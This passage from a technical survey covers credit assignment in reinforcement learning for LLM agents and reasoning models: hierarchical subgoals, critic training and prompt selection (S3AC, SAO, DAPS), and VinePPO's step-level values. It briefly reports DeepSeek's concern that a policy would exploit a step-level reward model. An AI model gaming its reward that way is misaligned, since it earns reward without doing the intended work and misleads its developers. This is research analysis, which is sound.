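Imitation uses no rewards, so better credit assignment can't explain the 8.3 points that subgoals added with imitation alone. The model learns from GPT-4's labels how to divide up a task, and short subgoals make each command easier to predict. The gain was larger with both imitation and reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning adds something too, but this evidence depends on model size. With both stages, subgoals added only 5.1 points to a 1-billion-parameter model and 4.4 to a 3-billion-parameter one.

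In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, the agent reads a brief summary of its progress instead of the full history, and learns from subgoals labelled by another language model, DeepSeek. It beat existing methods with imitation alone, which is another reason to credit the labels and the shorter input.

### Easier exploration

Subgoals can also help an agent succeed more often before training has assigned any credit, which gives any training method more successful episodes to learn from. Suppose an agent reconsiders its aim on each of ten turns and chooses well 80% of the time. It will choose well on all ten turns in only 11% of episodes. If it instead chooses an aim only three times, and carries out each one reliably, it will stay on course in 51% of episodes.

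*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a method without a critic. The model writes several complete plans for a task and tries each one, always choosing its most likely commands. Each plan's tokens receive a GRPO advantage based on that plan's result. HiMAC then keeps the best plan, makes several attempts at it, and gives GRPO advantages to the command tokens. Because these attempts all follow the same plan, differences in plan quality don't affect the commands' credit.

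With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HiMAC succeeded on 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, 3.8 points more than GiGPO. HiMAC changes both how the agent explores and how it receives credit, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration. PPO gained 13 points from using HiPER's prompt, which is clearer evidence that subgoals can help without subgoal-level credit.

A plan written in advance can't reflect what the agent discovers later. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that rewrote their plans after exploring a website completed more of their subgoals, even though the new plans matched human plans less closely. This result favours HiPER's approach of choosing subgoals along the way.

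### When the subgoal is wrong or ignored

HiPER and GLIDER treat a bad subgoal very differently. Suppose the agent has a clean knife and an 80% chance of success, but writes the subgoal "put the knife in a drawer" when the task calls for the side table. Following the subgoal leads to success 10% of the time, and ignoring it leads to success 90% of the time. If the agent ignores it one time in eight, its overall chance is now 20%. With exact values, HiPER assigns:

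| Decision | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Write the wrong subgoal | −0.6 |
| Follow it | −0.1 |
| Ignore it | +0.7 |

HiPER thus discourages the bad subgoal but also teaches the agent to disobey it. GLIDER rewards the actor for putting the knife in the drawer and leaves the planner to learn from the failure. That keeps the actor obedient, but it can punish good work on an impossible subgoal. In one of Hu and colleagues' recorded episodes, the actor puts a cup of juice on a stove and turns the stove on, as instructed, but earns 0 because the stove is broken.

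If HiPER's agent completely ignores its subgoals, they don't affect the return, so the exact advantages of writing and switching them are zero. The reward then doesn't train the agent to make its subgoals meaningful. Its commands can still receive credit and improve, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the agent follows its subgoals.

A successful episode can also contain bad subgoals. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, point out that you can't tell from the final reward whether a subgoal was bad or was executed poorly. They penalise subgoals that mention objects absent from the environment and, in successful episodes, subgoals that end with a failed command. A separate penalty applies when the agent repeats a command and gets the same result. These checks catch obvious mistakes, but they wouldn't catch the drawer subgoal, because the drawer exists and can hold a knife.

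When separate models plan and act, disagreement about the state of the task may be a more common problem than the actor departing from its subgoal. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that the planner and actor disagreed about the state at least once in 85.0% of failed episodes, while the actor departed from its subgoal in 31.1%. Correcting the actor's understanding of the state restored coordination even with the same subgoal, so better credit for the subgoal wouldn't fix this kind of error.

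A poor plan can also be worse than no plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 episodes in which programming agents received various plans in their prompts. A standard plan helped the agents fix more software problems, and periodic reminders made them follow the plan more closely, but a poor plan lowered their performance below the no-plan level. These agents didn't learn their plans through reinforcement learning, but the result shows the risk of training an actor to follow subgoals before the planner can write good ones.

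## How is the critic trained, and how can it choose the training tasks?

A critic of long text is hard to train, and its errors affect the advantages of every turn and token it scores. A well-trained critic can also estimate from the opening state how likely the agent is to succeed, so developers can use it to pick tasks of suitable difficulty before an episode begins.

### Why critics fail on long text

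Developers usually build a critic from a copy of the language model. They replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with a value head, a new layer that outputs a single number. The rest of the network is already trained on text, but the value head is untrained, so if policy training starts immediately, the first advantages are mostly noise.

The new head also interferes with training the network beneath it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, studied this problem in reasoning models. Write $h$ for the numbers the network computes at a token, $w$ for the head's weights and $R$ for the final reward. The prediction is $v=w^\top h$, and the loss $\tfrac12(v-R)^2$ has the gradients

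$$\nabla_w=(v-R)\,h,\qquad \nabla_h=(v-R)\,w$$

The first gradient trains the head and the second passes into the rest of the network. Because $w$ starts tiny, the second is much smaller. In a 35-billion-parameter model, the head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates. Training software usually clips the gradient, scaling all of it down when its norm exceeds a limit. A large head gradient can therefore trigger clipping that shrinks the already small updates to everything else.

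Early training data can also mislead the critic, because a weak policy rarely writes a long, correct answer. Shen and colleagues found that 5.0% of responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct at the start of training, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates. A critic trained only on the early responses may learn that long answers fail, and keep predicting failure after the policy has learned to solve hard problems with long answers.

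The correct predictions also change whenever the policy does. Suppose the shopping agent's chance of success from a results page rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because it has learned to pick better beds. A critic that still predicts 0.4 gives the next turn 0.3 too much credit.

Finally, an ordinary critic may not be able to do enough computation. It makes each prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers, but judging a half-finished proof may require many steps of reasoning. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) support this with results from complexity theory. For some constructed decision problems, computing the value function is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve such problems in a single pass. This doesn't prove that a single pass can't compute the value of a typical maths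 solution, so they also tested that.

One study trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would complete partial maths solutions correctly. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply across ten runs at each size. In the S3AC experiments, a 397-billion-parameter critic fitted its training data better than a 35-billion-parameter one. But the larger critic also had more data and a different policy to predict, so the comparison doesn't show whether size helps.

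### Pretraining the critic

VC-PPO, a 2025 method for long reasoning, trains the critic before updating the policy. According to Shen and colleagues, the critic learns from responses generated by a fixed initial policy. Verlog also pretrains its critic. VC-PPO and VAPO both use a separate $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic.

S3AC pretrains its critic on responses from policies of different strengths, so that the data includes long responses that succeed as well as long ones that fail. After 1,600 policy updates, the run with this critic averaged 80.78 on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.86 for a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses. The critic trained on varied data also predicted rewards better early in training, but the other gradually caught up. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because the varied data also had five times as many responses and almost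 ten times as many tokens. It also came from earlier experiments, which a developer training a model for the first time wouldn't have.

S3AC also starts the value head with smaller weights and raises the clipping limit from 1 to 10. Shen and colleagues tested the two changes separately, on different data, so the losses below are comparable only within each pair:

| Setting | Early loss | Final loss | Updates clipped |
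|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of typical size 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| Initial weights of typical size 1/2,049 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| Clipping limit 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| Clipping limit 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 12.5% |

Smaller weights clearly helped at first and helped slightly at the end. Raising the clipping limit stopped most of the clipping but didn't lower the loss. This may be because optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which would cancel much of the effect of shrinking them all by a similar amount.

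### Keeping up with the policy

The critic matters most when the agent attempts each task only once, because there is no group average to compare against. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method designed for this case. GRPO must wait for the slowest attempt in a group, and the policy may have changed since the other attempts finished. SAO can train on each episode as soon as it ends. The training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, includes SAO.

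SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update, so that the critic adapts faster than the policy changes. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, because they caused most of the instability in critic training. S3AC adopts both ideas and sets the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's.

Hou and colleagues removed these features one at a time when training a 30-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with Python. These are the percentages solved on two sets of competition problems:

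| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update instead of two | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The model scored 80.4 and 53.3 before reinforcement learning, so the version without a critic improved very little. The evidence for freezing attention is less consistent. Freezing it added 6.7 points on AIME 2025, or two of the 30 problems, but almost nothing on BeyondAIME.

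A critic can also help when the goal changes. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues twice changed the rewarded style during training. SAO recovered faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average still included rewards for the old style.

### Giving the critic information the agent lacks

SWEET-RL showed that a critic can judge turns better if it sees the reference solution. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applies the same idea to token-level training. Its critic predicts the final reward from the text so far, $h$, and private information, $z$. Each token's advantage is the final reward minus this prediction, $R-V(h,z)$.

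The private information doesn't bias the average update if, given the text so far, it is independent of the token the agent is about to write:

$$\mathbb E\big[V(h,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\,\big|\,h\big]=0$$

A reference solution meets this condition because it is fixed in advance, but the agent's own future steps don't, because they depend on its next token. In the extreme case, a critic given the final reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

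The private information helped on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tested with a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the agent fills in one cell per turn. The informed critic can check each move against the solution, while an ordinary critic has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, which may require solving most of the puzzle.

The critic doesn't need a reference solution. In a task about predicting what programs do, it instead saw three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. This informed critic did better than the group average used in GRPO, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse than that average. These comparisons measured rewards during training, with two or three runs per method.

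Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which relies on the group average until the critic proves useful. For attempt $i$ and token $t$, the baseline is

$$b_{i,t}=(1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{group}}+\rho\,V_{i,t}$$

where $b_i^{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other attempts in the group. Training starts with $\rho=0$. After each batch, TETHER finds the value of $\rho$ that would have predicted its rewards best, then moves the setting for the next batch slightly towards it. Suppose one of three other attempts succeeded, the critic predicts 0.7, and $\rho=0.25$. The baseline is then $0.75\times0.33+0.25\times0.7\approx0.43$, so a successful attempt's token gets an advantage of about 0.57.

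TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks in its own comparison, including formal mathematics. It still did worse than the plain group average on Sudoku, so starting cautiously reduced the harm from a poor critic but didn't eliminate it.

### Letting the critic reason before it answers

Shan and colleagues address the limits of a single pass by having the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The critic reads the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and the policy's recent average success rate. Its score divided by 10 is the predicted chance of success, $\hat v$.

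The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, then learns from real outcomes through reinforcement learning. If the attempt ends with reward $r$, the critic's own reward is

$$1-(r-\hat v)^2$$

This rewards the critic for accurate probability estimates. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time from some point, predicting 0.3 gives the critic an average reward of 0.79, while predicting certain failure gives it 0.70.

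Training on outcomes mattered more than general ability for predicting the policy's success. GPT-5's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A strong model can judge whether a step is correct without knowing how likely a weaker model is to finish the solution.

The reasoning critic was also better at comparing possible next steps. It identified the best of eight candidates 33.2% of the time, against 20.4% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing. Policies trained with it averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO. The gain is modest given that the method uses about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

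### Two layers instead of 28

*VETTA* goes in the opposite direction and makes the critic much smaller. Its critic keeps only the first two of the 28 transformer blocks, the main layers of the language model. This reduced the median time for critic predictions and updates in each training step:

| Benchmark | 28 blocks | 2 blocks | Critic's share of step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 152.0 s | 19.7 s | 25.6% → 3.8% |
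| WebShop | 92.2 s | 7.9 s | 27.8% → 4.3% |

Agents trained with the two-block critic also had higher average success rates than those trained with the full critic. The averages cover repeated tests of each trained agent, not repeated training runs, so they are stronger evidence that the two-block critic is adequate than that it is better.

HiPER's agents, by contrast, did much worse with a smaller critic, but that critic had to judge subgoals as well as commands. The task probably matters too. In ALFWorld, the text often states directly whether the agent has found an object or completed a step. A maths critic may have to check a calculation, so it may benefit more from having many layers or writing out its reasoning.

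On WebShop, agents trained with VETTA's shared critic and separate value heads succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for one shared head and 58.4% for two separate critics. Sharing may help because both kinds of prediction train the same small network.

In the SAO experiments, token-level critics seem to work better than turn-level ones. After 400 updates, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, and the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3%. However, the turn-level versions took a turn's value from its last token or from the average over its tokens, not from the state before the turn. If a turn makes success certain and the critic predicts this by the turn's last token, the value is already 1, so with $\lambda=1$ the turn gets an advantage of zero. VETTA avoids this problem by predicting each turn's value before the agent writes the turn.

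### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach the most

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, which happens often with very easy or very hard tasks. The table shows how often eight attempts would all end the same way for tasks with different chances of success, $p$:

| Chance of success | All eight attempts end the same way | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 0.02 |
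| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.09 |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.25 |

The last column is the variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0. With an exact baseline of $p$, a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has an advantage of $-p$. The average squared advantage is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)=\tfrac14-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. A task near 50% therefore gives a strong signal even when the agent attempts it only once. At 2%, nearly every attempt is an expected failure with an advantage close to zero.

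The agent also has more to learn from these tasks, so their large advantages don't just make updates noisier. Suppose success depends on one choice between a right and a wrong option. If an update raises the log-odds of the right option by a small amount $\epsilon$, the chance of success $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)\epsilon$, which is again largest when $p$ is one half. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves for several policy gradient methods that the useful part of the gradient becomes small relative to its noise as success rates approach 0% or 100%.

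### How S3AC chooses its prompts

Dynamic sampling generates all the attempts and then discards the uninformative groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward. S3AC tries to avoid generating such groups by using difficulty-aware prompt sampling (DAPS), which combines the critic's prediction with the results of earlier attempts at the same prompt.

S3AC rewards a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1, so DAPS first converts the critic's value for the prompt, $V(s_0)$, into a chance of success, $p_c$. It then calculates a combined estimate, $\hat p$:

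$$p_c=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{V(s_0)+1}{2},0,1\Big),\qquad \hat p=\frac{S+n_c\,p_c}{N+n_c}$$

$S$ is the number of successes in $N$ earlier attempts. The critic's prediction counts as much as $n_c$ real attempts. DAPS accepts the prompt with probability

$$a=a_{\min}+(1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

The factor of 4 makes the probability reach 1 at $\hat p=0.5$. The floor, $a_{\min}$, gives every prompt some chance of selection.

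Suppose the critic gives a prompt a value of 0.2, so $p_c=0.6$. The agent has solved it once in eight attempts, and the critic's weight is 4. The estimate is $(1+4\times0.6)/(8+4)\approx0.28$. The critic's 0.6 was too high, but the eight real attempts have pulled the estimate down. With a floor of 0.1, the acceptance probability is $0.1+0.9\times4\times0.28\times0.72\approx0.83$.

The same settings give these results for other prompts:

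| Critic's value | Earlier results | Estimated success | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| −0.8 | 0 of 8 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 8 of 8 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Shen and colleagues set the critic's weight to 3 and the floor to 0.3, except in one 35-billion-parameter experiment that used a floor of 0.1. The counts $S$ and $N$ shrink by 1% after every batch, so older results matter less. Training begins with 40 policy updates on uniformly sampled prompts, and DAPS then takes effect gradually over the next 80.

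To test DAPS, they compared it with uniform sampling from the same starting policy and critic, for the same number of updates:

| Model and attempts per prompt | Uniform sampling | DAPS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, eight attempts | 79.04 | 80.49 | 1.45 |
| 35B, one attempt | 74.40 | 76.94 | 2.54 |
| 1.5B, sixteen attempts | 30.87 | 31.08 | 0.21 |
| 1.5B, one attempt | 30.16 | 30.36 | 0.20 |

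The 35B scores are averages over seven benchmarks and the 1.5B scores are averages over three, all from the best checkpoint of each run. The 1.5B model's gains are too small to distinguish from chance. At 35B, the larger gain with one attempt makes sense, since dynamic sampling can't remove uninformative prompts when there are no groups.

With groups, DAPS also reduced the number of responses that dynamic sampling discarded. The table doesn't show that saving, because both versions trained on the same number of retained responses per update. Scoring the prompts takes some extra time, and the critic adds substantial time too. S3AC takes 27–40% longer per policy update than the critic-free version of GRPO it was compared with. That version uses only outcome rewards, and its scores are covered in the comparison of rewards in reasoning.

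### A separate model for choosing prompts

Developers who train without a critic can still use a value model to choose prompts. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a value model alongside the policy to predict the policy's chance of success on each prompt. Their method, PCL, favours prompts with predictions near 50%, so the selected prompts become harder as the policy improves.

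On two maths datasets, PCL found suitable prompts 12.1 and 16.9 times faster than testing them with real attempts did. Gao and colleagues report that it either performed best or reached similar performance in much less time. DAPS is convenient for developers who already use a critic, because it reuses the one that calculates token advantages. PCL needs an additional model but is simpler to add to GRPO.

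A success rate of 50% is a useful target for choosing prompts, but a batch that meets it could still consist of 100 nearly identical problems. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore rewards variety within the batch as well as closeness to 50%. *Actor-Curator* (2026) instead learns to choose problems that should improve the policy, and reports better results than PCL on a 3-billion-parameter model within 100 training steps.

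### Choosing tasks for agents

Agent training has more to gain from good task selection because each attempt can take many turns. DigiRL, the phone-agent method from Bai and colleagues, uses a critic to choose which recorded episodes to learn from. This critic predicts the chance of success from the instruction, and is separate from the critic that DigiRL trains for individual turns. DigiRL subtracts this prediction from the episode's result and keeps the episodes with the largest differences.

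For example, succeeding at a task with a predicted 0.2 chance of success scores +0.8, while succeeding at one with a predicted 0.9 chance scores +0.1. DigiRL therefore favours unexpected successes. The agent has already taken its turns when the success is scored, so this reduces training effort but not the amount of interaction.

WebRL, a 2024 method for web agents by Qi, Liu and colleagues, selects tasks before the agent attempts them. A language model writes new tasks based on ones the agent has failed. WebRL's critic then scores the starting state of each new task, and WebRL keeps the tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75. This range excludes tasks that seem hopeless or already easy, but includes more hard tasks than a range centred on 0.5 would.

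AgentGym-RL, a 2025 training framework by Xi, Huang and colleagues, sets its curriculum with a fixed schedule instead of a critic. It limits the agent to a few turns at first and raises the limit as training proceeds, so the agent learns to handle short interactions well and then explores longer ones.

A schedule is unaffected by bad predictions, but it also can't adjust to the agent's progress. If a task needs ten turns and the current limit is five, every attempt fails and a group-based method gets no training signal from it. A critic given the limit could postpone the task. The two could be combined, since the schedule controls the length of an episode and the critic controls which task the agent attempts.

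### When the critic is wrong

A critic's mistakes can affect both the updates and the choice of tasks. Suppose the critic gives an impossible maths problem a value of 0 on S3AC's scale, meaning a 50% chance of success. DAPS would initially accept the problem every time. Every attempt would receive a reward of −1, and with $\lambda=1$ the first token would receive an advantage of −1, as if the failure were a surprise.

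With $\lambda=1$, the critic's errors only add noise, but with a lower $\lambda$ they can also bias the updates. Still, Venkatraman and colleagues got better results in one experiment by lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.9999, which suggests a little bias can be worth accepting to reduce noise.

If the critic wrongly rates a task as hopeless, so the agent never attempts it, the critic gets no direct evidence of its mistake. S3AC's acceptance floor prevents this. Suppose the agent would solve a new problem half the time, but the critic predicts certain failure. With a floor of 0.1, DAPS still accepts the problem 10% of the time. If the agent then solves it in four of eight attempts, combining these results with the critic's prediction at a weight of 4 gives an estimated success rate of 0.33, which raises the acceptance probability to 0.90.

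Recovery is slower when the agent makes one attempt at a time. If the critic's prediction doesn't improve, DAPS considers this problem 20 times on average before the first success, because it accepts the problem one time in ten and the agent succeeds on half of those attempts.

Developers often monitor a critic through its explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts every reward perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. In the SAO experiments, updating the critic twice per batch gave a clearly higher score after about 400 training steps. But explained variance can't detect a constant error. If the critic overrates every problem by 0.6 on S3AC's scale, the score doesn't change, yet each predicted chance of success is 30 percentage points too high (up to the limit of 100%). Comparing predictions with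 actual success rates would reveal the error, and DAPS partly corrects it by including those rates in its estimate.

Newly written agent tasks have no earlier results that could correct the critic's scores. A strict cutoff like WebRL's also gives low-scoring tasks no minimum chance of being accepted, so if the critic wrongly scores a new task below 0.05, the agent doesn't get to try it.

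## Do finer rewards beat outcome-only rewards in mathematical and scientific reasoning?

A language model usually solves a maths problem or answers a science question in one long response, and it receives nothing from the environment until the end. The steps of its reasoning are therefore the units between the token and the episode. Developers can assign credit to these steps in two ways. In process supervision, a person or another model judges whether each step is correct. The second method keeps the single reward for the final answer and estimates how much each step changed the chance of earning it. The early debate was about process supervision, but the strongest recent results come from the second method.

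### From process supervision to DeepSeek-R1

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. Outcome feedback needed fewer labels to produce correct answers, but feedback on steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be free of errors. A model can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and a reward based only on the answer doesn't penalise either mistake.

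*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision in an experiment where reward models picked the best of 500 solutions to each problem. Models trained on step labels did significantly better than those trained on outcome labels, whatever the amount of data. Outcome labels from a large reward model also worked noticeably better than those from checking the final answer, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

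Picking among finished solutions is easier than guiding training, though, because a policy in training can drift towards steps that the reward model overrates.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then used outcome rewards to train R1-Zero, a first version of the model that reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. The final version was first trained on thousands of more readable examples. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models early on and dropped them. Its developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a policy would inevitably exploit such a reward model, and that the reward model would need its own retraining pipeline.

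These objections apply less to values estimated from the final reward. A rough division into steps makes the credit coarser but doesn't change the goal, and nobody has to judge a step in isolation. Shan and colleagues add that a value used only as a baseline leaves the average objective unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting errors in that value.

### VinePPO: restart from each step and count the successes

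Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with fresh attempts. The state of a maths solution is just the text so far, so the model can start again from any point in it. VinePPO has the current policy write $K$ continuations from the start of each step and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A=r+\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the step. Every token in the step receives the advantage $\hat A$, which is a TD error with $\gamma=1$. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

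VinePPO uses simple rules to divide a solution into steps. For grade-school problems, each line is a step. For competition problems, it also splits at punctuation outside formulas and tries to break up any step longer than 100 characters, for example at an equals sign.

Suppose a model writes a correct solution in three steps, with nine continuations from each starting point:

| Step | Successes before it | Successes after it | Advantage of its tokens |
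|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 |
| Find a useful substitution | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | +0.56 |
| Finish the calculation | 8 of 9 | Answer correct | +0.11 |

Outcome-only training with the same opening estimate would give all three steps +0.67. If the model instead made a mistake in the last step and answered wrongly, step-level credit would still give the substitution +0.56 but would give the last step −0.89.

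Nine continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's advantage. If the chance of success is 50% both before and after the step, the true advantage is 0, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24. Outcome-only training with an exact baseline would give the same step an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, so its estimate is about twice as noisy.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Responses could run to 1,024 tokens, and every method made 64 attempts at each training question. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH. It also did better on new problems than other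 methods at the same training accuracy.

The comparison with PPO is the cleanest, because the two methods differed only in their value estimates and used settings tuned for PPO. The published hyperparameter search for GRPO covers only the strength of its drift penalty, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap with GRPO.

VinePPO's updates were slower but more effective. This is how it compared with PPO on the way to PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

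| Model | Time per iteration | Updates needed | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| 7B | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

To find out why PPO lagged, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations. When they sampled five next steps, PPO's critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a good critic. A critic can score well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a problem.

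PPO's predictions also got worse later in a solution, while VinePPO's got better. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, compared with at most about 65% for PPO. Many of VinePPO's accurate estimates must come from steps where success or failure was nearly certain, because nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56.

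The computation required grows quickly with response length, because a longer response has more steps and each continuation is longer. Shan and colleagues estimate that VinePPO needs 4.3 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and nearly eight times as much as GRPO. They assume responses of 2,048 tokens, steps of 120 tokens and four continuations per step, which comes to about 34 tokens of continuation for each token of the response. With the same step length and number of continuations, a 24,000-token response would need 400 tokens of continuation for each of its tokens.

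### S3AC against a tuned GRPO

A critic avoids those continuations, so it is a more practical source of fine-grained credit for long responses. S3AC, the method whose critic training and prompt selection appear in the previous section, uses one to give each token its own advantage. Shen and colleagues compared it with GRPO-X, a version of GRPO with recent improvements such as dynamic sampling. The 1.5B models made 16 attempts per prompt and the larger ones made eight. The scores are averages over three to seven benchmarks, depending on the model:

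| Model | Longest response in training (tokens) | GRPO-X | S3AC | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,072 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16,384 | 29.5 | 31.4 | 3% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 50,000 | 76.4 | 80.5 | 17% |
| Intern-S2-397B | 62,000 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 15% |

S3AC scored highest on every benchmark with the two largest models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the 35B model's score from 67.8 to 74.9 and the 397B model's from 88.9 to 90.5. The 35B model gained only about 1.5 points on each of two AIME competitions, where GRPO-X already scored around 90. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO-X scored slightly higher than S3AC on two of the five benchmarks.

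Token-level credit doesn't explain the whole difference. All the S3AC runs except the largest also used the critic to choose prompts. Without prompt selection, the 35B model reached 79.0, so selection accounts for roughly 1.5 points of its 4.1-point gain. S3AC also produced longer responses. Near the end of training, the 35B model averaged 25,200 tokens per response with S3AC and 20,300 with GRPO-X. Better credit may have taught the model to reason for longer, or the extra length may have raised the scores for some other reason.

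S3AC also takes 27–40% more time per policy update, and Shen and colleagues compared the methods after similar numbers of updates rather than equal training time. They didn't systematically repeat training with different random seeds, which matters most for the 1.5B models, where the gains are small. The 12 comparisons at 35B and 397B agree, which is stronger evidence, although all of a model's benchmarks test the same training run.

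### One attempt per prompt

Shen and colleagues also trained with a single attempt at each prompt, which rules out group averages. The two methods without a critic, REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE, compare each reward with the average for the whole batch:

| Model | REINFORCE++ | FlashREINFORCE | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.4 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 25.0 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
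| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 70.4 | 67.4 | 80.9 |

FlashREINFORCE beat S3AC by 0.6 points on R1-Distill-1.5B. Response length may have contributed to the gap, because 29.3% of S3AC's test responses hit the token limit, compared with 11.8% of FlashREINFORCE's.

At 35B, both methods without a critic improved at first and then declined. The table uses each run's best checkpoint, so S3AC's 10.5-point lead isn't just due to that decline. But the lead may not come from finer credit within a response. Suppose the model solves half the problems in a batch and fails one that it solves only 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the batch average gives that failure an advantage of −0.5. A critic that correctly predicts the 10% success rate gives the first token an advantage of only −0.1. Part of S3AC's lead therefore probably comes from adjusting for each prompt's difficulty, which group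 methods do using other attempts at the same prompt.

S3AC scored 80.9 with single attempts and 80.5 with groups of eight, but the single-attempt run used 8,192 responses per batch and the group run used 4,096. With 4,096 responses per batch, single attempts scored 76.9, so groups helped when the number of responses was the same.

### When an ordinary critic adds little

Shan and colleagues compared their reasoning critic, which writes out an analysis before giving a score, with an ordinary critic (VC-PPO) and with GRPO. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method and repeated the last two with new random seeds. These are the averages over six maths benchmarks:

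| Method | Training runs | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 49.96 | 49.50–50.22 |
| Ordinary critic | 3 | 50.85 | 50.39–51.23 |
| Reasoning critic | 1 | 51.90 | one run |

The ordinary critic beat GRPO by only 0.17 points in the first run of each, and by 0.9 points over three runs. The reasoning critic did better, but about 90% of its lead over GRPO came from two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It made no difference on MATH 500 and scored slightly lower than GRPO's average on AIME 2025. It needed about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, including the critic's pretraining.

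An ordinary critic did slightly worse than GRPO's group average on the program-prediction task of Venkatraman and colleagues, but the same kind of critic beat the group average on Reasoning Gym, a mixture of automatically generated puzzles.

All these experiments rewarded only the final answer. They test ways of dividing that reward, but don't show whether accurate outside judgements of each step would help more.

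### Is verifying each step necessary in theory?

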